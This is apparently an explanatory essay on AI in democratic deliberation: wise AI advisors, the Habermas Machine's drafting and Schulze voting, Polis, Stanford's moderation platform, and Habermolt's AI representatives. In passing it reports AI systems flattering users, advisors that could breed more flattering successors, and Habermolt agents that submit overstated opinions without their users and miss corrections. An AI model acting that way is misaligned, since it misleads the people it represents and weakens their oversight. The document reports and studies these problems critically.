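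Piran has designed a stricter test, in which a good advisor should change its recommendation when the facts change but not when someone merely insists. For example, advice to put missing children on the watchlist may need to change if an independent trial shows that the cameras often misidentify children, but not because the minister asks for a third time. An advisor gets no credit for consistently repeating a bad answer. The full test would use 256 scenarios and could require 1.24 million human ratings, not counting the work of settling disagreements between raters. It would then check whether the scores predict good decisions better than a model's general ability does, which nobody knows yet.

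Some evidence suggests that more capable models don't automatically give better advice. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with popular human replies to 300 posts in an online forum about self-discipline. Experts who didn't know who had written each reply preferred the AI advice. But GPT-5, the newer model, was only slightly less flattering than GPT-4o and no better overall. Both models are now old, and findings about self-discipline advice may not apply well to advice on policing.

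### The wisdom explosion

Many researchers expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI designs more capable AI, which designs still more capable AI. Leong proposes aiming for a wisdom explosion instead. A team would build an AI advisor and use it to make better choices, including which advice to trust, which of their own assumptions to question, and how to build the next advisor. If the team chose well, the next advisor would be wiser and would help with the one after that. People would remain part of this loop, and Leong especially likes the idea of several organisations running it together and sharing resources.

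Such a loop need not lead to an explosion. Suppose the first advisor improves the team's judgement by 10 points on some invented scale, and each later advisor adds a fraction *g* of the previous gain. The total improvement is then

10 + 10*g* + 10*g*² + … = 10 / (1 − *g*).

If *g* is 0.5, the team eventually gains 20 points, and if *g* is 0.9, it gains 100. The gains are unlimited only if *g* is at least 1. Leong argues that wiser people gain further wisdom more easily because they are better at recognising good advice, but nobody has measured *g*. He also thinks a level only somewhat beyond human wisdom might be enough. The loop could also make the team less wise. If the first advisor flatters the team, the team may approve a second one that flatters it more.

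The people also limit how fast the loop can run. If they need six months to find out whether an advisor's suggestions worked, ten rounds take five years. At METR's latest rate, the length of software task that AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, so it would grow about 3.2-fold during each round.

Leong thinks building wise AI advisors is safer than racing to build more intelligent AI. Powerful AI spreads through open publication and espionage, and people who act without thinking gain an advantage from it. Reckless people are less likely to want a wise advisor, and may lack the judgement to build one or ask it useful questions. If they got one anyway, it might show them they were being foolish.

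The last claim is the weakest. A dictator also wants to avoid large errors, and advice that helped him do so could keep him in power. Johnson and colleagues are more hopeful, because people who reason wisely tend to cooperate more and care more about the common good. Leong himself doubts that this would carry over to machines, because he sees no reason why a wise AI couldn't have bad goals, just as an intelligent one could.

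### Why advisors, and what has changed since 2024

Leong prefers advisors to wise agents that act on their own because people can make up for some of the AI's weaknesses. An official who knows her town may catch an advisor's mistake before anyone acts on it. Advisors could also be useful before AI is reliable enough to act alone, and people could later consult them about whether to build autonomous agents. Johnson and colleagues likewise expect AI to support human wisdom in the medium term without replacing it.

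In 2024, Leong planned to train advisors to imitate examples of how wise people think. After leading a project on the subject at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, he still finds that approach promising but no longer treats it as the main one. He now wants many groups to try different methods, and spends more of his time helping the field grow. He has found funders more interested than he expected. He also wants people to build prototypes while others work on the theory, because those who wait for a complete theory can miss a practical problem that ruins the idea.

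### Insight that nobody can check

*Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* argues that wisdom is mostly intuition. An experienced firefighter may know that a building is about to collapse without being able to say why. The essay draws a parallel with AlphaGo, an AI system that learned to play the board game Go. One part of AlphaGo suggests promising moves almost instantly, and another works through what might follow. The essay identifies wisdom with the instant suggestions, which AlphaGo can't justify.

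If early advanced AI had better intuitions than people, they would have to take its important advice on trust before they had good reason to. The essay therefore argues for a "Peter Singer AI", named after the philosopher, which would reason step by step from shared moral beliefs, rather than a "Dalai Lama AI", which would offer insights that nobody could verify. People would supply the moral intuitions themselves, at least until they had good evidence that the AI was trustworthy.

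Leong replied that he holds the opposite position. Part of the disagreement is about what "wisdom" means. Grossmann has told him that people in most of the cultures Grossmann has studied associate wise decisions mainly with deliberation, which is much closer to the Singer model. But Leong admits that wisdom sometimes means knowing what to do without being able to explain it, so a test that rewards good explanations could miss some kinds of wisdom.

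Because of this objection, the panel should give an advisor's conclusion no weight beyond the reasons that come with it. An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, because panellists can check for themselves whether a violent partner could exploit the watchlist. But they have no way to tell why the advisor mentioned that danger and left out another.

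### False claims, lost control and lost time

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that trustworthy advisors could help humanity agree on how to handle dangerous AI. If most people and governments had advisors that reasoned well by shared methods, they might all recognise the same danger and know that others did too. Rivals could then agree to slow down with less fear that the other side had misunderstood the situation. Goldhaber insists that nobody should build an advisor to promote a particular policy, because people would stop trusting it.

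One of Goldhaber's reasons for doubt is what he calls truth-washing, where many companies will say their AI is truthful and customers may be unable to tell which claims are true. He hopes that evaluations, audits and shared institutions will help, but an auditor would struggle to certify wisdom now because the most relevant tests are unfinished. The panel's organisers could test an advisor on an old policing decision to see whether it predicts what went wrong, but its training data may include the outcome.

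He also fears that using advisors could gradually take power away from human decision-makers. This could happen even if the advisors only gave advice. An official who rejects a recommendation and turns out to be wrong will have to explain herself, while one who follows bad advice can blame the machine. Rules that leave the final decision with a person don't remove this pressure to follow the advice. Johnson and colleagues treat it as an open question whether wise AI would strengthen people's own wisdom or weaken it through lack of practice.

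Finally, trustworthy advisors may take longer to build than more powerful AI, and so arrive too late. Leong replies that wisdom may not need the most powerful models, since the wisest people aren't always the cleverest. He concedes that OpenAI's o1 made this less likely. It did better by spending more computing power on each answer, which suggests that good advice may also need a lot of computing power. His preference for advisors offers a stronger reply, because a team can start with today's models and correct them as it goes. But Piran's study raises doubts about the long-term judgement of the advisors that could start now.

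### Choosing an advisor without being wise

The people who most need a wise advisor may be the worst at choosing one. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* notes that people don't always recognise good advice. It also mentions a study in which people rated an AI's moral reasoning as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than a human's. Those ratings could mean the reasoning was good or merely that it sounded good.

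Leong accepts that his loop needs some wisdom to start, but he thinks it doesn't need much. People mainly need to be open-minded enough to escape a bad set of ideas. Recognising expertise is also often easier than having it, as when Daphne recognises it in her junior colleague. Neither reply helps much when a minister wants an advisor that agrees with him.

The panel's organisers could let the police and the campaigners each try several advisors on practice questions and veto any they distrust. An advisor that neither side vetoed might still be unwise, but it would be less likely to favour either side.

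### A recommendation or a list of considerations

An advisor that makes recommendations might tell the panel to limit the watchlist to missing children and to adults at immediate risk of serious harm. It might add that officers who find a missing adult should never reveal her location without her consent. The proposal is sensible, and fifty tired people could approve it in five minutes.

An advisor that sets out considerations would describe the same dangers without proposing a rule. It would explain that speed matters most for young children, that some adults have good reasons to hide, and that the police may not know which ones. It might mention that a ban on revealing locations protects people only if every officer follows it. It would also describe several possible rules and who might suffer under each. The panellists would still have to decide how much risk to a woman in hiding they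 would accept to find a confused elderly man sooner.

The second advisor leaves more of the decision to the panel, because members have to weigh the considerations before they have anything to vote on. With the first, they can vote without weighing anything. The second still influences them through which considerations it lists and how it describes them, so they would need to check the list much as they would check a briefing.

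The extra thinking takes time. If the panel has fifteen questions and spends forty minutes on each, it uses ten of its twelve hours. It could instead accept the advisor's recommendations on minor matters, such as how often the police should publish statistics, and ask it for considerations on questions where a mistake could get someone hurt. The panellists should sort the questions themselves, because an advisor that sorted them would be deciding which dangers the panel discusses.

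## AI mediators that help groups settle disagreements

By Sunday afternoon the panellists know the evidence and have thought about it, but they still disagree. Some would let the police use the cameras freely, others want a judge to approve each use, and a few want a ban. The ministry expects one set of recommendations. AI mediators do the drafting in place of a human facilitator, who would normally collect objections from each table and rewrite a draft until most people could accept it.

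### Fishkin's trilemma

James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, argues that democracies want political equality, wide participation and careful deliberation but can rarely have all three at once, a problem known as Fishkin's trilemma.

| Method | Equal voice | Wide participation | Careful deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| National vote | Yes | Yes | No |
| Online forum | No | Yes | Sometimes |
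| Deliberative poll or citizens' panel | Yes | No | Yes |

The panel gives its fifty members an equal voice and time to think, but it leaves out everyone else in the country. Inviting more people would soon ruin the conversation. In a one-hour meeting, ten people can speak for six minutes each, while a thousand would get less than four seconds.

But a thousand people can write at the same time, and a language model can read what they write. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, examine whether AI could ease the trilemma this way. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and their main example is the company's own Habermas Machine.

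### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reported the largest experiment on AI mediation in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, October 2024). They modelled their system on a "caucus mediator", who meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept.

Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person had five minutes to write a private opinion. The opinions averaged 65 words. One language model turned them into 16 candidate group statements. A second, smaller model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the statements, and a voting rule picked a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeated this process to produce several statements for the group to see.

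The participants then ranked those statements themselves, and the same voting rule chose the group's winner. Each person wrote a private critique of the winning statement. The system used the critiques to write new statements, and the group ranked these too. Finally, everyone chose between the first winner and the revised one.

The second model learned from rankings by earlier participants. It gives each statement a score *r* for each person. The probability that she prefers statement A to statement B is then

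1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>))).

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A scores one point higher. In tests that removed parts of the system, the simulated election mattered most for winning people's approval.

### A simulated election with three panellists

Suppose three panellists, Amir, Beth and Carol, have written their opinions, and the system has drafted three statements. "Publish" lets the police use the cameras if they publish the results every year. "Warrant" requires a judge's approval except in emergencies. "Pause" stops all use until the software has been independently tested. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10 to keep the arithmetic simple.

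| Panellist | Publish | Warrant | Pause | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 9 | 6 | 1 | Publish, Warrant, Pause |
| Beth | 1 | 4 | 9 | Pause, Warrant, Publish |
| Carol | 5 | 8 | 2 | Warrant, Publish, Pause |

Counting first choices gives a three-way tie. The Habermas Machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time and picks one that beats every other. Warrant beats Publish by two to one, with votes from Beth and Carol, and Pause by the same margin, with votes from Amir and Carol, so it wins. If the comparisons form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its narrowest win. It also handles near-identical drafts well, which are likely among 16 candidates and would split the vote if only first choices counted.

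The system could add up the scores instead. Warrant would still win, with 18 points to 15 for Publish and 12 for Pause. But suppose Amir writes so angrily that the model predicts he would give Publish 10, Warrant 2 and Pause 0. Publish would then win by 16 points to Warrant's 14. Under the Schulze method, Warrant would still win because Amir's ranking hasn't changed.

He could still gain by lying about the order of his preferences. If he pretends to prefer Pause to Warrant, Publish beats Pause, Pause beats Warrant and Warrant beats Publish, all by two to one, so his defeat becomes a tie. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine assumes people are sincere, and that some may learn to manipulate it after using it several times.

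Honest people can lose out too if the model misreads them. If it swaps Carol's first two choices, Publish wins. The swap could happen because she expressed herself badly, or because her kind of English is less common in the model's training data. Carol will later rank real statements herself, but only the ones the system shows her, and Warrant may no longer be among them.

### AI and human mediators

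To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement that the group liked best. The other five members then saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and people tend to rate longer statements more highly. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers allowed for length. A separate group of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

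The 56% preference for the machine is a narrow win over amateur mediators. The comparison also left out the critique round, so the human mediators couldn't hear objections to their drafts and revise them. Professional mediators spend much of their time doing this, and the experiment doesn't show how the machine would compare with one.

Participants' critiques improved the machine's own statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, people preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of choices. They might have preferred it merely because they had helped revise it, so the researchers ran another test with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but only some of the new statements took them into account, and participants ranked those statements higher.

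### Whether groups became less divided

The machine's developers trained it to write statements people would approve of, but the participants' own views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other, so a group of five split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about 8 points, roughly the effect of one more person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

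Agreement didn't increase among 372 participants who read and rated one another's opinions without seeing any group statement. This is good evidence that the statements helped, and that people didn't converge just because they learned what the others thought. But these participants also couldn't reply to one another, so we don't know whether the machine does better than an ordinary conversation. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so a good compromise may have this effect whoever writes it.

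The group statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. The researchers measured this with a model that turns text into numbers, which they used to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, rising to 36% after the critiques. People's views nevertheless moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

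The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population in age, ethnicity, income and other respects. They met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no clear link between the slant of the statements and these shifts. But everyone in the assembly used the machine, so we can't tell whether the same people would have shifted without it. Unlike the panel, the assembly also heard no experts.

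All these experiments took place in 2023 with Chinchilla, a model much weaker than today's. A new mediator would probably write better statements.

### Fifteen minutes a question

The AI mediator drafted a statement in seconds, but each question took about 15 minutes because people had to write, read, rank and criticise. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators don't reduce the time people spend on these steps.

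If a human mediator needed five minutes for each of the two drafts, each question would take 25 minutes, and the panel's fifteen questions would take 6.25 hours. With the machine, they would take 3.75 hours, leaving more than eight of the weekend's twelve hours for hearing evidence and talking.

AI mediation could ease the trilemma because the time per question should stay roughly the same as the group grows. The 2024 experiments did not test this, since their largest groups had five people. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues worry that a statement written to please a thousand people might be short and bland. It would also be hard to check whether the system had made up some of the opinions behind the statement.

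They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine the statements ten at a time, and finally combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. However, a minority's objections could be lost. If 200 residents oppose the cameras and two sit at each table, all 100 statements may favour the cameras. Unless those statements recorded the objections, the machine would have no record in the later stages that a fifth of the residents objected.

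### Polis and the map of disagreement

A group can also end up with a set of widely supported proposals instead of a single statement. On the online platform Polis, participants submit short proposals and vote on one another's. Software sorts people who vote alike into groups and shows which proposals have support in more than one. The vTaiwan programme used Polis to discuss how Taiwan should regulate ride-hailing apps, and the results contributed to legislation. Austria used Polis in its national citizens' assembly on climate policy.

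Polis finds shared ground by multiplying a proposal's levels of support in the different groups. If 90% of one group and 20% of another support a proposal, it scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A proposal with 60% support in both scores 0.36, although its average support is only slightly higher. For the panel, such a map could show that supporters and opponents of the cameras both want an independent test but disagree about warrants. But Polis records votes on short proposals and does little with the reasons behind them.

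Both Polis and the Habermas Machine might favour vague proposals, because people can interpret them however they like. For example, everyone could agree that "the police should use the cameras proportionately" and later argue about what that means. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested this with data from both systems in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. One co-author, Michiel Bakker, also helped lead the work on the Habermas Machine.

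They measured how far people disagree about what a proposal allows in specific cases. If a share *x* of raters think it permits a case, the disagreement is

4*x*(1 − *x*).

Suppose the case is scanning a football crowd. The score is 1, the maximum, if half the raters think "proportionately" allows it, and 0.36 if 90% think so. A proposal's ambiguity is its average score over many cases.

Vaguer proposals did not win more support across groups in any of four Polis discussions. Among the Habermas Machine's statements, the vaguer ones got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, and won over hardly any opponents. This is reassuring, but language models did the rating. In the only comparison with people, on rules about free speech at universities, the models' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.48. Dong and colleagues also can't rule out that another feature of the vague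 proposals, such as length, explains the result.

### Automated moderators at Stanford

Stanford University's Online Deliberation Platform uses software to moderate video discussions among groups of 8 to 15 people. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) describe how the software runs a queue of speakers, cuts off long speeches and privately encourages quiet people to talk. It also uses language processing to suggest arguments the group has barely discussed. It doesn't summarise, correct false statements or look for consensus, because Stanford tells its human moderators not to do these things either.

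| | Habermas Machine | Polis | Stanford platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people do | Write opinions and critiques, rank statements | Write short proposals and vote on them | Talk in small groups |
| What the software does | Drafts group statements | Groups people who vote alike | Manages turns and prompts speakers |
| What comes out | One statement | A map of agreement and disagreement | Changes in individual opinions |

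More than 30,000 people used the Stanford platform between 2018 and 2025. In the largest event, in December 2022, 7,863 people in 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual worlds. In a Finnish experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to meet with a human moderator in person, to meet with one by video, or to use the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions. Results were mostly the same in a later trial in Nepal, which used sound but no video.

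The platform therefore seems able to replace a human moderator without changing the outcome much. It saves organisers a lot of money because they don't need a venue or a trained moderator for each group. Participants don't have to travel, but the discussion itself still takes as long, and the Finns were scheduled for almost six hours. Gelauff and colleagues say they haven't managed to reproduce online the friendships that people form over coffee and meals.

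### Use by governments

Governments have used AI more to sort what the public says than to draft compromises. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that AI helped Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses from residents about a bitterly disputed land-use question, and that similar tools have been tried in the European Citizens' Panels. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that 468 people deliberated about AI regulation on the Stanford platform in March 2024.

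These uses have real political consequences, but none involved asking residents to rank and revise a statement written by AI. Palomo Hernández writes in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that, as of 2025, only the Habermas Machine's developers had tested it. Participants in those tests had no stake in the result. A police union or campaign group that expected the statement to become law would have much more reason to do what Amir did.

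### People who never talk to one another

Palomo Hernández, a political theorist, argues that using the Habermas Machine isn't deliberation, because participants write and rank alone and never have to defend an opinion to someone who disagrees. That description of the design is accurate. If Beth thinks Amir has misunderstood how watchlists work, she can tell the machine but not Amir, who will learn of her objection only if it appears in the next draft.

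A critique in Communications of the ACM adds that the 2024 study measured agreement but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another more. The study's surveys cover a little of this. Participants often said they had learned about other views and almost never felt unwanted pressure to change their own, but learning about a view doesn't necessarily mean respecting the person who holds it.

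In reply, Tessler and colleagues argue that privacy is an advantage because people may say what they really think when nobody can judge them for it. They accept that people may build less trust and empathy than they would face to face, which could make an agreement harder to carry out. How much this matters depends on the purpose, since former enemies in a peace process need to trust one another but a committee agreeing on the wording of a document may not. They also point out that a decision affects many people who didn't take part in the discussion, and that including more of them is a benefit to weigh against the loss of direct conversation.

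The panel could talk first and then use the machine to draft. The AI Reflector experiment by Li and colleagues also used AI alongside live discussion. A human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts before showing them to the tables, as Tessler and colleagues also suggest.

### Agreement without good reasons

The Habermas Machine chooses statements by how much people are likely to approve of them. Palomo Hernández objects that deliberation should instead test reasons, and may rightly end in disagreement. He thinks the developers misread Habermas. In his reading, Habermas wants people to argue in a way that is open to agreement, but doesn't treat agreement as the goal and has called consensus "unattainable". *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar argument by another critic, Volpe.

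Part of the objection goes too far, because the process can end without agreement, contrary to what Palomo Hernández writes. The machine only has to produce a statement, which participants are free to rate badly, and most groups in the first set were still not unanimous at the end. Tessler and colleagues also use "common ground" in a weaker sense than consensus. For example, a statement might record that the group agrees on an independent test and disagrees about warrants. They describe the machine's output as a proposal for people to criticise, amend or reject, and oppose using it to make binding policy.

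The more serious problem is that the system rewards agreement rather than accuracy. If four of the five people at a table believe the cameras caused the fall in crime in Croydon, a statement that repeats the claim will probably score better than one that questions it. The fifth person can object in her critique, and the revised statement may give her view extra weight, but it will do so because she disagrees, whether or not she is right. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the system cannot check facts and that misinformed opinions can produce a misinformed statement.

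In 2026 they proposed adding other tools around the mediator. An AI system could answer factual questions from a balanced set of documents, or help participants challenge one another's claims as users of X do in Community Notes. For the panel, this would mean checking each draft against the brief before anyone votes. That would catch the Croydon claim, but not a weak argument that contains no false facts.

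### Trust in a neutral machine

People may accept the machine's statement because they believe a machine has no opinions of its own. The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this concern in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they suspect that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand the choices built into it. Pearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?* quotes their warning that voting rules can produce "very different collective choices from the same inputs".

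The election among Amir, Beth and Carol supports them. A panellist who thinks the machine simply found the middle of the group doesn't know that someone chose the rule it used.

It is unclear whether this belief affected the 2024 results. The researchers told participants in the main experiments that an algorithm wrote the statements, but didn't measure how objective participants thought it was. An experiment could settle this by showing people identical statements, some labelled as written by a person and some as written by AI. If the AI label raised approval, some of the AI's success would come from its reputation.

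Giving everyone an equal vote is a choice, and Spang and Coeckelbergh argue in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes* that the system should consider who has the most to lose. If the cameras misidentify Black women more often, the two Black women at a table have more at stake than the others, but the Schulze method counts everyone's rankings equally. The developers could change the rule to give some people more weight, and Tessler and colleagues see this flexibility as a strength. But somebody would then have to decide whose stakes are higher, and the panel might find it harder to agree on that than on the cameras.

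Tessler and colleagues propose explaining the system to participants, showing them its predictions and letting them correct mistakes. They also worry that some people distrust algorithms even when the results are good. Showing Carol her predicted ranking would let her fix it in seconds. It wouldn't show whether a different voting rule would have chosen another statement, but the organisers could check this by running the panel's final rankings through several rules. If Warrant wins under all of them, the choice of rule made no difference; otherwise, the panel could spend part of Sunday afternoon deciding which rule it wants.

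## AI representatives that deliberate while people are absent

Ruth, one of the fifty panellists, has to work on Sunday. An AI mediator can't help her, because she would still have to spend 3.75 hours reading, writing and ranking for the panel's fifteen questions.

*Habermolt* proposes what it calls AI-delegated deliberation, in which a person explains her views to an AI agent that takes part in discussions while she is away. She can then inspect and correct what it said in her name. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, by two of the same researchers, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, is mainly about people who would otherwise have no say, such as tenants whose committee is deciding on a rent increase, a decision for which nobody convenes a citizens' panel.

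### The outcome she would have reached

In 2018, César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which software agents would help citizens take a position on far more policies than they have time to study. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested part of this idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the others better than a rule that assumed people always prefer proposals from the candidate on their own side of politics. The work dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

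A representative also has to respond to what other people propose. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, suggest that an agent represents someone well if the group reaches an equivalent outcome to the one it would have reached with her there. The agent doesn't have to use her words. In simplified form, its error is

max | *E*[approval of the outcome with Ruth] − *E*[approval of the outcome with her agent] |,

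where *E* is an average over many discussions and the maximum is over the decision procedures the agent might face. A perfect agent scores zero.

Taking the maximum stops a useless agent from passing. Suppose the other four people at Ruth's table vote three to one in favour of the cameras. Under majority voting, the cameras win however her agent votes, so an agent that tosses a coin still reaches the right outcome. If a proposal needs four votes out of five, her agent's vote decides the outcome, and tossing a coin gives the wrong result half the time.

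Jarrett and colleagues tried this on records of 1,662 discussions that used the Habermas Machine. They trained agents to write only a participant's critique of the draft statement, based on the opinion that person had already written, which is roughly what Ruth needs on Sunday. When trained agents replaced one participant's critique, or the whole group's, the final statements scored about as well as the originals. But a model estimated those scores, and no participant read the new statements.

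The experiment also used only one decision procedure, which tends to ignore unusual critiques, so a poor substitute for one person could do little damage to the result. One participant had worried that a heavy wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. A small trained agent agreed with the draft on this person's behalf, while a larger one raised the worry. Jarrett and colleagues want to use such agents to simulate discussions in advance, and say they aren't advocating them as substitutes for human accountability.

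The agent's designers must also decide which of Ruth's wishes it should follow. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) notes that researchers usually score AI representatives as delegates, by how closely they match what people say they want now. It argues for also considering trustees, which act in a person's interests even when the person currently wants something else. If a witness on Sunday reveals a serious fault in the cameras, a delegate would stick to Ruth's Saturday opinion, and a trustee would act on its own idea of what is good for her. Neither would do what Ruth would have done, which is listen to the witness and then make up her own mind.

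### How Habermolt works

On Habermolt, the website that the paper describes, an agent first interviews its user and saves what it considers important in a written memory, which it uses in every later debate on the user's behalf. The agent's questions can influence the user's answers. In Low and Duys's example, a parent leans towards banning social media for under-15s when asked about children's mental health online, but against a ban when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

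The user sets a timer, which the site calls a heartbeat. Each time it goes off, the agent looks through the open debates and joins those where it judges it knows her views well enough. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences from memory, without asking her. Its instructions require a clear claim in the first sentence and forbid hedging or giving both sides, though it may say it has no clear position. She can also send it into a particular debate, in which case it first interviews her about the topic.

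Agents can read one another's opinions, and any agent can propose a statement for the whole group. Each agent ranks all the statements, and the Schulze method combines the rankings to pick a winner, as it does in the Habermas Machine. Debates have no rounds, so a new statement may arrive after most agents have ranked the others. The site puts it in the middle of each existing ranking, where it stays until that ranking's agent next runs and moves it.

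Once a week, the user gets an email about the action by her agent that a language model judges most likely to misrepresent her. A link takes her to a page where she can edit the opinion, ask for a rewrite or withdraw it. The site then recalculates the winner.

### Opinions that sound alike

By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 debates, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. *Habermolt* compares opinions within the same debate by turning each into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. If we picture two lists, *a* and *b*, as arrows, their cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

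similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| How the agent wrote the opinion | Average similarity | Angle | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, without the user | 0.745 | 42° | 766 |
| From memory, by agents hosted outside the site | 0.747 | 42° | 107 |
| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 50° | 33 |

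Agents that had just interviewed their users wrote more varied opinions than agents that wrote on their own. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions in the second group began with "Technical safety governance is". The paper counts a memory as substantial if it has at least 200 characters, or about two sentences. All but one of the agents met that threshold, but some may still have known very little about their users.

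Longer memories don't seem to make agents' opinions more distinct, though. If anything, agents with longer memories wrote opinions slightly more like the others, with a correlation of 0.15. The agents hosted elsewhere probably ran on a wider range of models, and their opinions were just as alike. One explanation is that agents fall back on what a language model would write about the topic anyway.

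The similarity score doesn't measure whether an opinion is right for its user. If fifty people agree, their agents should produce fifty similar opinions, and an agent that invents an eccentric view will look distinctive. Opposite opinions can also score as similar, because "police should need a warrant" and "police should not need a warrant" share a topic and almost all their words. And people who sit through an interview on a topic may have had more individual views about it to begin with. A better test would be to have users write their own opinions for debates their agents had already joined, and compare them with what the agents wrote.

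### Popular statements and useful ones

*Habermolt* also compares ten ways of producing a group's statement, using ten of the site's debates. Two language models rated each statement on how well it represented the participants and how easily a government could act on it. The second scale ran from 1, for a bare principle, to 5, for something close to draft legislation. The site's own method scored highest for representation, but the two models gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 for practicality. A single model that read all the opinions and was told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

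The judges disagreed about how well the specific statements represented people. One judge preferred the specific statement to an ordinary AI-written one in 26% of its clear verdicts, and the other did in 87%. A ministry could ask for specific statements, but it would need to ask the people themselves whether they still agreed.

### Whose agent gets its way

People who have tried being represented by an agent mostly found it fair. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans helped divide budgets among AI safety priorities by joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them after a short interview, or giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants rated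 the first two about equally fair. No participants deliberated with other humans, so the results can't show how sending an agent compares with joining a human panel.

Participants also changed their own preferred budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. This suggests that people can still reconsider when an agent represents them, though some of the change is probably noise because people rarely give exactly the same numbers twice. Participants also rated the process as it happened, whereas Ruth will be at work. Some still felt they had no agency, and one said their agent had been "steamrolled".

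An agent's influence depends partly on how it behaves. Anthis and colleagues also ran 6,000 discussions between Gemini agents representing fictional people. On average, a person's wishes were 6.2 points closer to the budget of a group that included their agent than to the budgets of other groups. Telling an agent to write 100 words per message instead of 5 increased this gap by about 3.4 points, and making it as uncooperative as possible instead of as cooperative as possible increased it by about 3.1. In a separate set of discussions between agents from five companies, those running on Claude had the most influence. A panellist who knew this could get more than an equal say. The organisers could prevent some of it by giving everyone the same model and word limit.

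### Eight users out of 91

Habermolt relies on users to correct their agents. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have checked what their agents submitted. Low and Duys write in the Cooperative AI Foundation article that they added revision as an afterthought and now care about it most. They think people don't check an agent when the debate won't change anything. This might be less of a problem for a panel that advises ministers.

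In the few corrections on record, users softened the agents' claims, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting", and asked the agents to acknowledge other positions alongside the users' own. Instructions that forbid hedging and giving both sides would tend to make agents overstate claims and leave out other positions. The agents' rewrites sometimes missed the point of a correction. When one user objected that Soviet central planning had failed, the agent conceded this but still argued for world government, and the user gave up.

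Correcting the agent's memory changes only its future opinions. If the agent has made the same mistake in ten earlier debates, the user has to find and fix each one. The average agent has written about 15 opinions, so reviewing them all at four minutes each would take about an hour. A more useful agent would take longer to review because it writes more opinions.

People who check what an AI writes for them may not change much. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to edit AI-written paragraphs until they reflected their political opinions. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, usually lightly, and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. The AI versions made the writers seem more alike and more extreme to readers who didn't know which versions were the AI's.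 Most writers had said they didn't want to seem more extreme, but warning people about this in a follow-up experiment had no reliable effect. Light editing isn't always careless, though, since many writers said the AI had expressed their opinion better than they had.

People can also fail to notice when their choices are reversed. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers, and the researchers then secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants noticed 9% of the swaps. In earlier research, people were better at spotting changes to their own moral attitudes, but they still missed about two-thirds of them.

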